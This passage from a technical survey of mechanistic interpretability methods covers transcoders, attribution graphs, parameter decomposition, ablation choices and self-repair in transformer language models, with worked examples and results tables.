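4. The second-layer MLP block applies $F$ to this input and the previous state.

Cabannes and colleagues call the whole arrangement an iteration head, although it involves two attention heads. Trained models showed the expected attention patterns. When they forced the heads to follow these patterns exactly, accuracy remained perfect. Removing either head's attention to its expected target reduced accuracy to near chance.

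In another test, researchers trained a model to copy its inputs, then retrained only the second-layer MLP block to compute parity. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. This supports the claim that the attention heads fetch the inputs in the same way for different rules, while later parts of the model apply the rule.

Training did not always produce this circuit. In models with short internal vectors, the second head sometimes attended only to every other position, and the first layer supplied the inputs in between. A one-layer transformer also learned to write correct parity sequences, although it has too few layers for an iteration head. Even in a toy model, therefore, success on the task does not establish which mechanism the model uses.

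Cabannes and colleagues suggest that large language models develop similar circuits for multi-step reasoning, but they do not test this. The toy task is also unusually simple, since each input is one token and the model can read positions from the residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues note, models with rotary position embeddings do not add positions to the residual stream, so the first step would have to work differently in them.

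### Simplified proxies on unfamiliar data

A simplified proxy uses the original model's weights, but the simplification may work only on data like that used to construct it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this for attention heads. They simplified queries and keys either by using singular value decomposition to keep only the directions along which these vectors varied most across a sample of training sequences, or by replacing each vector with the nearest of a limited number of cluster centres.

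In the first experiment, two-layer transformers learned to match 20 types of brackets nested up to 10 deep. Friedman and colleagues then reduced the queries and keys in the second layer to as few as four dimensions. The simplified model still made nearly all the same predictions as the original on bracket arrangements from the training set, but its predictions differed considerably on new arrangements, which the original handled almost perfectly. The reduced queries and keys seem to have kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer details that the original needed for new arrangements.

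The second experiment used four-layer transformers that predicted the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java, then simplified one head at a time by reducing its queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16. They measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original on characters that the original had predicted correctly. The gap between Java and other programming languages was largest for names that had appeared earlier in the code, when the simplified head was one that behaved like an induction head. Agreement on these names was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on languages that were not in the training data. A researcher relying on this simplified model would underestimate how well the head copies names in unfamiliar languages.

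A proxy can make a model look worse or better at generalising than it is, depending on the test and the simplification. The code models and their proxies showed no clear gap on Java with deeper nesting than in training. Friedman and colleagues also simplified the bracket models by giving all of a head's attention to its highest-scoring position. This proxy matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, where the original was right only about 75% of the time.

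These experiments used small models and simplified one component at a time. Researchers have since trained replacements for much larger parts of a model, and these raise the same problem.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input, using features of which only a few are active at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

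$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\right), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features.

Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced all MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with a transcoder of 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

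A local replacement model, used to study a particular prompt, adds the transcoder's reconstruction error back at every layer and position, and fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. Its output on that prompt therefore matches the original model's exactly, but the construction guarantees this match, so it is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

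With these values fixed, the input $h_t$ to a feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of node $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to feature $t$. Each term becomes an edge in an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features, input tokens, reconstruction errors and possible output tokens. Ameisen and colleagues then prune the graph, typically removing about 90% of the nodes while losing 20% of the behaviour it explains.

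An error node has no incoming edges, so a researcher cannot trace its influence further back. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph did not show what led the model to refuse. They measure this problem with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that they can trace back to the input tokens. For one prompt, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

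As with Information Flow Routes, the attention weights are fixed, so the graph doesn't show why heads attend where they do. Ameisen and colleagues drew a graph for the "Aunt Sally" example in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It connected the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but left out the matching of the two "Aunt" tokens, which the work on toy transformers had explained.

Cross-layer features can also change the apparent mechanism. On a prompt about capitals, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps in which features for Copenhagen activated one another. The cross-layer transcoder represented the whole chain with features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but less faithful if the original model builds up the signal step by step.

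### Decomposing the parameters

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided up the original model's weights instead of training new features to imitate its activations. They approximate each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads from one direction, $v_c$, and writes to another, $u_c$. A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance at each token as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training keeps these numbers small while requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same when each subcomponent is multiplied by a mask between $g_c$ and 1. A mask can therefore partly or completely remove a subcomponent with importance 0, but must leave one with importance 1 intact.

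Removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once is too weak a test. If two of them push the output in opposite directions, removing both may leave it unchanged, even though removing only one would change it. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also use adversarial masking, in which an optimisation procedure searches for the permitted masks that change the output most.

The method was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were used in total, with an average of 205 at each token. Subcomponents in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, so a single head may not be the right unit for describing a function.

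They then looked for the subcomponents that predict "his" after "The prince lost" and "her" after "The princess lost". The table shows the probability of the right pronoun.

| Right pronoun | Subcomponents in the graph | Original model | Importances used as masks | Adversarial masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "his" | 160 | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.383 |
| "her" | 150 | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| "her" | 6 | 0.586 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

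Adversarial masking lowered the probability of "his" from 0.512 to 0.383, so the graph of 160 subcomponents still leaves out some of the relevant computation. The graph of six, which Bushnaq and colleagues selected without adversarial masking, is much less complete, although it seems to offer a neat explanation. Four of its subcomponents carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and two respond to the verb.

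With the importances as masks, the six subcomponents give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does. They would score about 1.5 on the measure of sufficiency defined earlier. They are enough to promote "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. Outperforming the original model is therefore a warning sign that a circuit omits something.

How robust a graph looks also depends on how many optimisation steps the search takes. The pronoun tests used four. For the decomposition as a whole, the KL divergence between its output distribution and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because a long search can exploit slight interference from parts that otherwise hardly matter. They have no settled rule for how much robustness is enough.

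The method is not clearly better than transcoders either. It reproduced the model's predictions with fewer active units when each method used its standard training objective, but not when all the methods used the same one. However, the transcoders did worse when tested on an objective they were not trained on.

### Testing a surrogate

A replacement model must at least agree with the original on ordinary outputs, and the measured agreement depends heavily on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a transcoder-based replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the same most likely token as the original 98.7% of the time. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 50%, because Anthropic excluded easy tokens. The paper also concludes from this agreement that poor decomposition was not the reason it found no circuit of a particular kind at that size.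 That conclusion is too strong, because a replacement can produce the same output through different internal steps.

A simplified model should also agree with the original on data that wasn't used to build it. This test data should differ in specific ways, such as a new language or deeper nesting, and researchers should report results separately for each component and type of prediction. An average over all heads and characters would have hidden the 61% that Friedman and colleagues found for one head.

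*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies this kind of test to transcoders. Using a fixed transcoder in GPT-2 small changed the cross-entropy loss by 0.020 on financial filings and 0.047 on adversarial examples. Of the methods compared, adapting the transcoder to unlabelled activations from the new texts gave the best results on all nine measures for GPT-2 small. Adapting it requires samples of the new data, so this method cannot help with inputs that nobody anticipated.

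The surrogate and the original should respond alike to the same intervention. This matters most for local replacement models, which match the original exactly until someone changes an activation. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. An attribution graph is therefore more reliable for effects that span a few layers than for those that span many.

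Finally, researchers should look for the predicted component in the original model. If a large model contains an iteration head, one of its attention heads should attend to the relevant input at each step of the reasoning. Disrupting that attention should damage the answers more than disrupting matched controls does. Parameter decomposition makes such tests easier because its subcomponents are parts of the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues removed two subcomponents from the original model, and the probability of a closing bracket on a prompt with an open angle bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.046.

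A failed search is harder to interpret. The large model may use a different mechanism, as the one-layer transformer did for parity, or it may spread the same function over several heads, which a search for a single head would miss.

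## Removing a component by ablation

The most common way to test a component in the original model is ablation, which replaces its output with a value that carries no information about the current input. If $M$ is a measure of performance on which higher is better, the effect of ablating a set of components $S$ is

$$\Delta(S) = M(\text{intact model}) - M(S \text{ ablated})$$

A positive effect means the model did worse without the components. If $M$ is a loss, the two terms swap places. The effect includes the ablated components' influence through later components, which direct logit attribution leaves out.

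### Choosing the replacement value

Four replacements are common. In the table, $a(x)$ is the component's output on prompt $x$.

| Method | Replacement for $a(x)$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | a vector of zeros | How does the model do with the component deleted? |
| Mean ablation | the average of $a$ over a reference dataset | Does it matter how the output varies across that dataset? |
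| Resample ablation | $a(x')$ for a randomly chosen prompt $x'$ | What happens if later components receive another prompt's output? |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that minimises the loss | How well could the model do without any information from the component? |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes a component's output as $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is the average output and $\delta(x)$ is a deviation that depends on the prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. When García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) shrink models in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, they delete a component if they tested it with zero ablation and replace it with a fixed bias vector if they tested it with mean ablation.

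Suppose head A writes $(4, 0)$ on every prompt. A later component produces a logit difference of 3 if the first entry it reads is above 2, and 0 otherwise. Zero ablation of head A reduces the logit difference from 3 to 0, so the effect is 3. Mean ablation replaces head A's output with its average, which is also $(4, 0)$, so the effect is 0. Resample and optimal ablation also give an effect of 0.

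In another model, head B writes $(4, 1)$ on half of the prompts and $(4, -1)$ on the rest. The later component again needs a first entry above 2, but it also uses the second entry to choose between two names. Mean ablation replaces head B's output with $(4, 0)$, which favors neither name, so the logit difference falls from 3 to 0, as it does under zero ablation. A researcher who used only zero ablation would give both heads a score of 3, although only head B carries information about the prompt.

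Both answers for head A are right, because the model does need the vector. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its mechanism is known. At each position, the transformer computes what share of the tokens so far are "x". One attention head takes only position information from the input embeddings. This information is the same for every prompt, so resampling that connection leaves it intact, while zero ablation destroys it.

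Conmy and colleagues had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, so three search algorithms based on resampling seemed to have missed it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections and redefined the correct circuit as the connections needed under resampling. All three algorithms then recovered it perfectly. For the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the researcher wants to include how the model decides to output a name at all, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that decision for granted.

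Mean ablation also requires a reference dataset, which determines what counts as constant. Researchers usually average separately at each token position, which can leak information when prompts differ in length. If only one prompt is long enough to reach the last position, the average there is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, therefore take a single average over all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards. When they apply zero ablation, they leave the padding token at the start unchanged because that token is the same for every prompt.

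### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm performance. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, either by making the prompt look like a different one or by producing a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

A model may rely on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, it can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5, and the resulting loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ measures the value of the missing information. If a researcher instead inserts the component's output for the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the infinite loss overstates that value.

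Optimal ablation keeps spoofing as small as a constant can. If $f(x)$ is the model's normal output and $f_a(x)$ its output with the component fixed at $a$, the expected loss and the optimal constant are

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_a(x), f(x)\big), \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a)$$

The optimal constant gives the smallest gap because its loss is the minimum of $g$, and none of the other methods can have a lower loss. Zero ablation has a loss of $g(0)$ and mean ablation a loss of $g(\mu)$. Resample ablation draws its replacement at random, independently of the current prompt, so its loss is an average of values of $g$. Any loss above the minimum must come from spoofing, because the optimal constant also contains no information about the prompt.

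There is no general formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, training only the constant. If the rest of the model responded linearly to the component and the loss were squared error, the mean would be optimal under mild assumptions. Language models are far from linear, and in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation gives a much lower loss than mean ablation. The table shows results for single attention heads and MLP blocks on the indirect-object task, with loss measured as KL divergence from the model's normal predictions.

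| Method | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap (median) | Rank correlation with matched-prompt patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable without giving the model any more information. The last column compares each ablation method's ranking of components with the ranking from a form of activation patching that changes only the names in the prompt. Optimal ablation's ranking agrees with it most closely, and zero ablation's least.

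Resampling does badly here because the prompts come from several sentence templates. The replacement activation often comes from a different word in a different sentence, which adds a lot of misleading information. On the greater-than task, where all prompts share a template, the loss from resampling was relatively low.

Optimal ablation also has limits. If a component always carries strong and exact information, there may be no neutral constant to replace it with. Li and Janson also acknowledge that optimising the constant may elicit a mechanism that the model didn't previously use for the task, although they consider this unlikely for complex tasks. A small gap would then show that the model can do the task without the component, but not that it normally does so.

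The choice of replacement matters less when the effects are large. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between samples. Removing five random heads reduced performance by about 6%.

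The variants do not always give the same result. *Thinking Sparks!* compared five heads linked to reasoning with five other heads in a model trained to reason at length. Mean ablation of either set lowered the score on competition mathematics from about 60 to about 50, so the paper used zero ablation for its main experiments. One reason it gives is that the prompts were too varied to provide a good reference dataset. But the two sets may have mattered about equally, and choosing a method because it shows a difference between them risks assuming in advance that the reasoning heads matter more.

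### Where to intervene

Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small, mentioned earlier, is a good model for the remaining steps. It is also easy to repeat, since the main run took under four minutes without a GPU.

The first step is to make sure that the code removes the intended head. In each layer of GPT-2 small, 12 heads each produce a vector $z_h$ of 64 numbers. The attention block joins these into a vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by an output matrix. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the equivalent sum with a gate $\xi_h$ for each head:

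$$\text{attention output} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \xi_h\, W_O^h\, z_h$$

Here $W_O^h$ is head $h$'s slice of the output matrix. All gates are normally 1, and setting one to 0 removes that head's entire contribution.

Zeroing a slice of 64 numbers in the output instead does not remove a head, because the matrix has already mixed the heads by then. The program will still run without an error, since the output also has 768 numbers. For example, if a block has two heads that write $(3, 1)$ and $(2, -2)$, their total is $(5, -1)$. Removing the first head should leave $(2, -2)$. Zeroing the first entry of the total leaves $(0, -1)$, which is not what remains after removing either head.

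Huang found this mistake in existing ablation code. On a copying task, the effects measured with the faulty and correct methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no overlap. A faulty ranking can look convincing because zeroing a slice of the output does change the model's predictions.

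Huang's code therefore tests the ablation before each experiment. It checks that the ablation zeroes the requested slice of the output matrix's input and leaves the rest unchanged, and that switching the ablation off restores the original output exactly.

### Choosing a metric

Huang used two tasks. In the copying task, the model received four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to produce the fourth. For example, the correct answer to "river apple stone cloud . river apple stone" is "cloud". The control task was to add two numbers between 1 and 20. The intact model had the following results on 200 examples of each task.

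| Task | Accuracy | Mean log-probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 99.5% | −0.83 |
| Addition | 0.0% | −7.44 |

Accuracy on addition cannot fall any further, so every ablation would appear harmless. Accuracy on copying can fall, but only if the right word is no longer the most probable. A log-probability of −0.83 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.44. If an ablation lowers this to 0.30 and no other word has a higher probability, accuracy won't change, but the log-probability will fall by about 0.38 and so show the damage.

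Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that accuracy can also exaggerate differences between components. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.0 logits, and one head adds 1.1 to this lead while another adds 0.9. Removing the first head makes the answer wrong, but removing the second does not. Judged by accuracy, only the first head would seem to matter, although the two contribute almost equally.

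Log-probability also has a ceiling. If only two answers are plausible and the right one leads by 8 logits, its log-probability is about −0.0003. Reducing the lead to 5 lowers it only to −0.0067. Huang's copying task avoids this problem because the model is far from certain. On a task where the model is nearly certain, the logit difference is a better choice because it would fall by the full 3.

Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most, but they recommend computing several metrics, which takes little extra compute once the model has run. They also advise looking at the individual logits, because an ablation that pushes all predictions towards uniform will shrink the logit difference even if it does nothing specific to the task.

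Researchers often report the ablated model's logit difference as a percentage of the intact model's. Averaging both differences over the prompts before dividing is safer, because the percentage for a single prompt can become very large when the intact model's logit difference is close to zero. When Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt of the indirect-object task, a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

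### Held-out data and matched controls

To avoid testing heads on the examples that selected them, Huang divided the 200 copying examples in half before measuring any effects, and proceeded as follows:

1. Ablate each head in turn on the discovery half and record the average fall in log-probability.
2. Select the five heads with the largest effects.
3. Measure the average effect of these five heads on the held-out half.
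4. Compare it with the average effects of 1,000 random sets of five heads.
5. Compare it with another 1,000 sets that have the same number of heads from each layer but contain none of the selected heads.

All the control sets reuse the effects Huang had already measured for the 144 heads, so they require no further runs of the model. Every figure is therefore an average over heads removed one at a time, and the experiment does not show what happens when all five are removed together.

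| Heads | Average effect on held-out examples, in nats | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 |
| Random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched sets | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

A nat is the unit of log-probability when using natural logarithms. The first range is a 95% confidence interval, and the other two run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the random draws. An effect of 0.412 nats means removing one of the selected heads typically cut the probability of the right word by about a third, compared with 3% for a random head. No random or layer-matched set had as large an effect, which gives a p-value of 1/1,001, the lowest possible with 1,000 draws. The ranking was stable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves.

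Matching by layer becomes difficult when the selected set is large. *Thought Anchors* (2025) ablated up to 512 heads of a reasoning model, about 27% of the total. The selected heads were concentrated in late layers, so random heads from the whole model would have been a poor comparison. In some of these layers, more than half of the heads were selected. With 60% selected, for example, only 40% were left, so a third of a same-sized control had to come from the selected set. This overlap makes the control more damaging than it should be and the difference between the sets harder to detect.

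When a set contains different types of component, its controls should also match the number of each type. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) give each control set the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks as the circuit under test. MLP blocks made up about 4% of the components in one of their models but up to 41% of a circuit. Controls chosen without regard to type would consist almost entirely of heads, so comparing them with the circuit would partly measure the difference between heads and MLP blocks.

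### Testing for specificity

Comparing a selected set of heads with random sets can show that it matters more than most, but not that it matters specifically for one task. Huang tested whether the five heads mattered specifically for copying by subtracting their effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets (p = 0.078). This implies that ablating the heads also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27 nats, roughly two thirds of the drop for copying.

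Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, after committing to report the result. The selected heads again had larger effects than both kinds of control, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001), so the procedure supports a claim of specificity in that model but not in the other.

Addition is a questionable control because GPT-2 small cannot add. If the log-probability of the right sum falls below its initial −7.44, the model has not lost an ability to add, and it might only have become less likely to output a number. A better control would be a task that the model does about as well as copying but that requires a different computation.

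Li and Subramani made a broader comparison, across six tasks and five models of up to 4 billion parameters. They used a fast approximation to activation patching to find a circuit for each task, then zero-ablated it on held-out examples. For most tasks, this lowered accuracy more than ablating a matched control did. But ablating the circuits of the other five tasks lowered accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points with zero ablation and 1.6 points with mean ablation.

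The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. A matched control drawn from outside the circuit cannot reveal this problem, because it excludes the components that every task depends on. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but few neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

### What a drop in performance supports

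If ablating a component reduces performance on held-out data, and by more than ablating matched controls does, the intact model depends on the component's output for the behaviour. This is an intervention effect, the third rung of Huang's ladder, and it does not establish what the component computes.

The five heads that Huang selected (0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0) illustrate the gap between affecting a task and performing it. Induction heads perform copying, but the three heads in layer 0 cannot be induction heads because no previous-token head comes before them. The known induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 are not on the list. Every later layer reads the output of the layer-0 heads, so removing one of them could disrupt copying even if the copying happens elsewhere.

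Huang also used only zero ablation, which can disturb later layers even when the component carries no information about the task. Later components may rely on the constant part of its output, as with head A in the example above. Removing a large vector also changes how layer normalisation scales the rest of the residual stream. In simplified form, normalisation divides the stream's vector by its length. If the vector is $(3, 4)$, its length is 5 and later components receive 0.6 as the first entry. If a head wrote the 4 and a researcher removes it, the length falls to 3 and the first entry becomes 1 after normalisation, even though the ablation left the 3 unchanged.

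A useful check is to repeat the experiment with mean or optimal ablation. If the effect largely disappears, it came mostly from the constant part of the component's output. If it persists, the prompt-dependent part probably matters, though either method can still add misleading information. Li and Janson point out that almost any change to a single component creates a combination of activations that the model never produces by itself, because its activations are so closely related.

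Ablation can also raise a model's score. *Thinking Sparks!* set 5 to 10 heads of Qwen3-8B to zero while the model answered without extended reasoning. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 30.0% to 36.6%, but its score on another competition fell from 67.4% to 61.4%. The rise amounts to two problems, too few to conclude that the heads were hurting performance. A consistent improvement on a larger sample would suggest that the component pushes the model away from the right answer, as the negative name movers do in the indirect-object circuit.

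### Why a null result is weak evidence

When an ablation shows no effect, the experiment may have failed to detect one. Accuracy may have been at its floor or ceiling, or the prompts may not have required what the component does. With few prompts, a moderate effect can also be hidden by variation between them, so a confidence interval is more informative than a statement that the effect was not significant.

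Opposite effects can also cancel in the average. If removing a head raises the logit difference by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average effect is zero. A plot of the effect on each prompt would reveal this, and so would the KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' predictions. The KL divergence is positive whenever the predictions differ, whether they get better or worse.

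Of the four replacements, optimal ablation gives the most informative null result. If a constant works as well as the component's real output, the model does not need the component's information about the prompt to make the same predictions. A null result with mean ablation supports the same conclusion, but only relative to the reference dataset. If the correct completion of every prompt in that dataset is a name, the component could still cause the model to produce a name.

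Even then, the component may be important in the intact model. Another component may perform the same function in parallel, as in the "or" case described earlier, or later components may change their output to compensate.

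## When other components make up for the one removed

When either head A or head B is enough for a behaviour, ablating them one at a time shows no effect, and only removing both reveals that they matter. The mismatch between the joint effect and the single effects is the interaction between the two heads. If $\Delta$ is the ablation effect defined earlier,

$$I(A, B) = \Delta(\{A, B\}) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B)$$

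| Case | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Effect of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| The heads contribute separately | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| The task needs both heads | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

A complete account of $n$ components would require an experiment for every subset, or $2^n$ experiments. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Testing only the 10,296 pairs is feasible, but if any one of three heads is enough to perform a function, removing any pair will have no effect on it, because at least one of the three will remain.

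### How researchers found self-repair

When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers in the indirect-object circuit, the backup name movers took over much of their function. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this interaction on prompts where the intact model's logit difference was 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered it by 0.28, and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads together lowered it by 1.30, about twice the sum of the drops from removing each head alone, and left half of the original difference.

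The same thing happens with whole layers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers while a model recalled facts and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might have led it to learn backups.

GPT-2 small compensates in two ways when its name movers are removed, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues showed in *Copy Suppression* (2023). The name movers' output normally makes the backup heads attend less to the correct name and the negative name movers attend more to it. Without that output, the backup heads attend to the name more and raise its logit, while the negative heads attend to it less and so suppress it less.

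Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text and found self-repair throughout. The repair was partial and noisy, and its extent varied greatly from head to head. They attributed part of it to layer normalisation and part to MLP neurons that oppose a head's output and do so less when the head is removed.

The direct contributions that Gong and colleagues report, in logits, suggest that the two routes are about equally important in the indirect-object circuit.

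| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

The backup heads account for slightly less than half of the recovery. The remaining heads include the negative name movers, so weaker suppression probably explains much of the last row. Gong and colleagues do not break that row down by head, however.

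### Conditional Co-Ablation

A backup is hard to find in the intact model because it may do nothing there. Gong and colleagues prove this for an extreme case. Let $q$ be 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are not, and let $b$ be the backup's activation, normally 1. If the model's output depends on $q + (1-q)\,b$, then $b$ is multiplied by zero when $q = 1$, so ablating the backup doesn't change the output and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero, as for a head with no function.

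Their method, Conditional Co-Ablation, therefore measures every head twice:

1. Ablate each candidate head in the intact model and record how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the known heads, here the three name movers, and keep them ablated.
3. Ablate each candidate again and record the further change.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

If $z_0$ holds the intact model's logits, $z_S$ the logits without the known heads $S$, and $u$ is a candidate, the score is

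$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}\left(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}\right), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar{v})^2$$

where $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$ and $\bar{v}$ is the average of $v$ weighted by these probabilities. Gong and colleagues average $\mathcal{E}$ over prompts. It measures the change in the whole output, so the score doesn't require knowing the right answer. A head that matters equally before and after the removal scores zero, however important it is.

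The change in a candidate's effect also includes its interactions with every subset of the removed heads, so there is no need to measure each interaction separately. Scoring the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small takes 283 ablated runs per prompt.

The table shows how well three rankings separated the eight documented backups from the other candidates.

| Basis of the ranking | AUROC | Backups in the top 20 |
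|---|---|---|
| Effect in the intact model | 0.60 | 0 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.76 | 3 |
| Growth between the two | 0.94 | 6 |

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as near the bottom of the intact ranking, but an AUROC of 0.60 puts them around the middle on average. Still, a researcher who followed up only the top 20 heads would have missed all eight. The growth ranking works about as well with mean or resample ablation, but only four of its top eight heads are documented backups.

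Gong and colleagues checked whether the result depended on which heads they removed. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and size of the change to the output. Removing these sets instead gave an average AUROC of only 0.40.

They also tested whether the selected heads carry out the repair. With the name movers removed, they fixed the outputs of the top eight heads at their values from the intact run, so these heads could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied widely. Heads chosen by how closely their activity tracked that of the name movers gave a larger drop of 1.97, so a large drop alone does not identify the backups.

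The real backups are less hidden than the proof might suggest, since they already contribute 0.57 logits in the intact model. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name identifies the backups with an AUROC of 0.96, without any ablation. This ranking requires knowing what a backup should attend to, while Conditional Co-Ablation requires knowing which heads to remove first. The evidence is also weaker for other mechanisms. Across twelve tests on four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between growth and measured repair averaged only 0.12.

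Gong and colleagues also scaled the name movers' outputs down in four equal steps instead of removing them outright. The size of the backups' output, relative to its size in the intact model, rose from 1.00 to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15. On average, at least, the rise was almost exactly proportional to the amount removed. If the backups switched on only once the name movers had failed, it should have come late.

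### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) predict a proportional response. In their account, later components already oppose the signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength. Ablation lifts that opposition, so nothing new has to switch on.

They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the logit difference between the right and the wrong verdict.

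Whatever value $v$ a researcher gives a core neuron, it corresponds to a dose $\lambda$ of its signal. If $a$ is the neuron's normal activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner statement, then

$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

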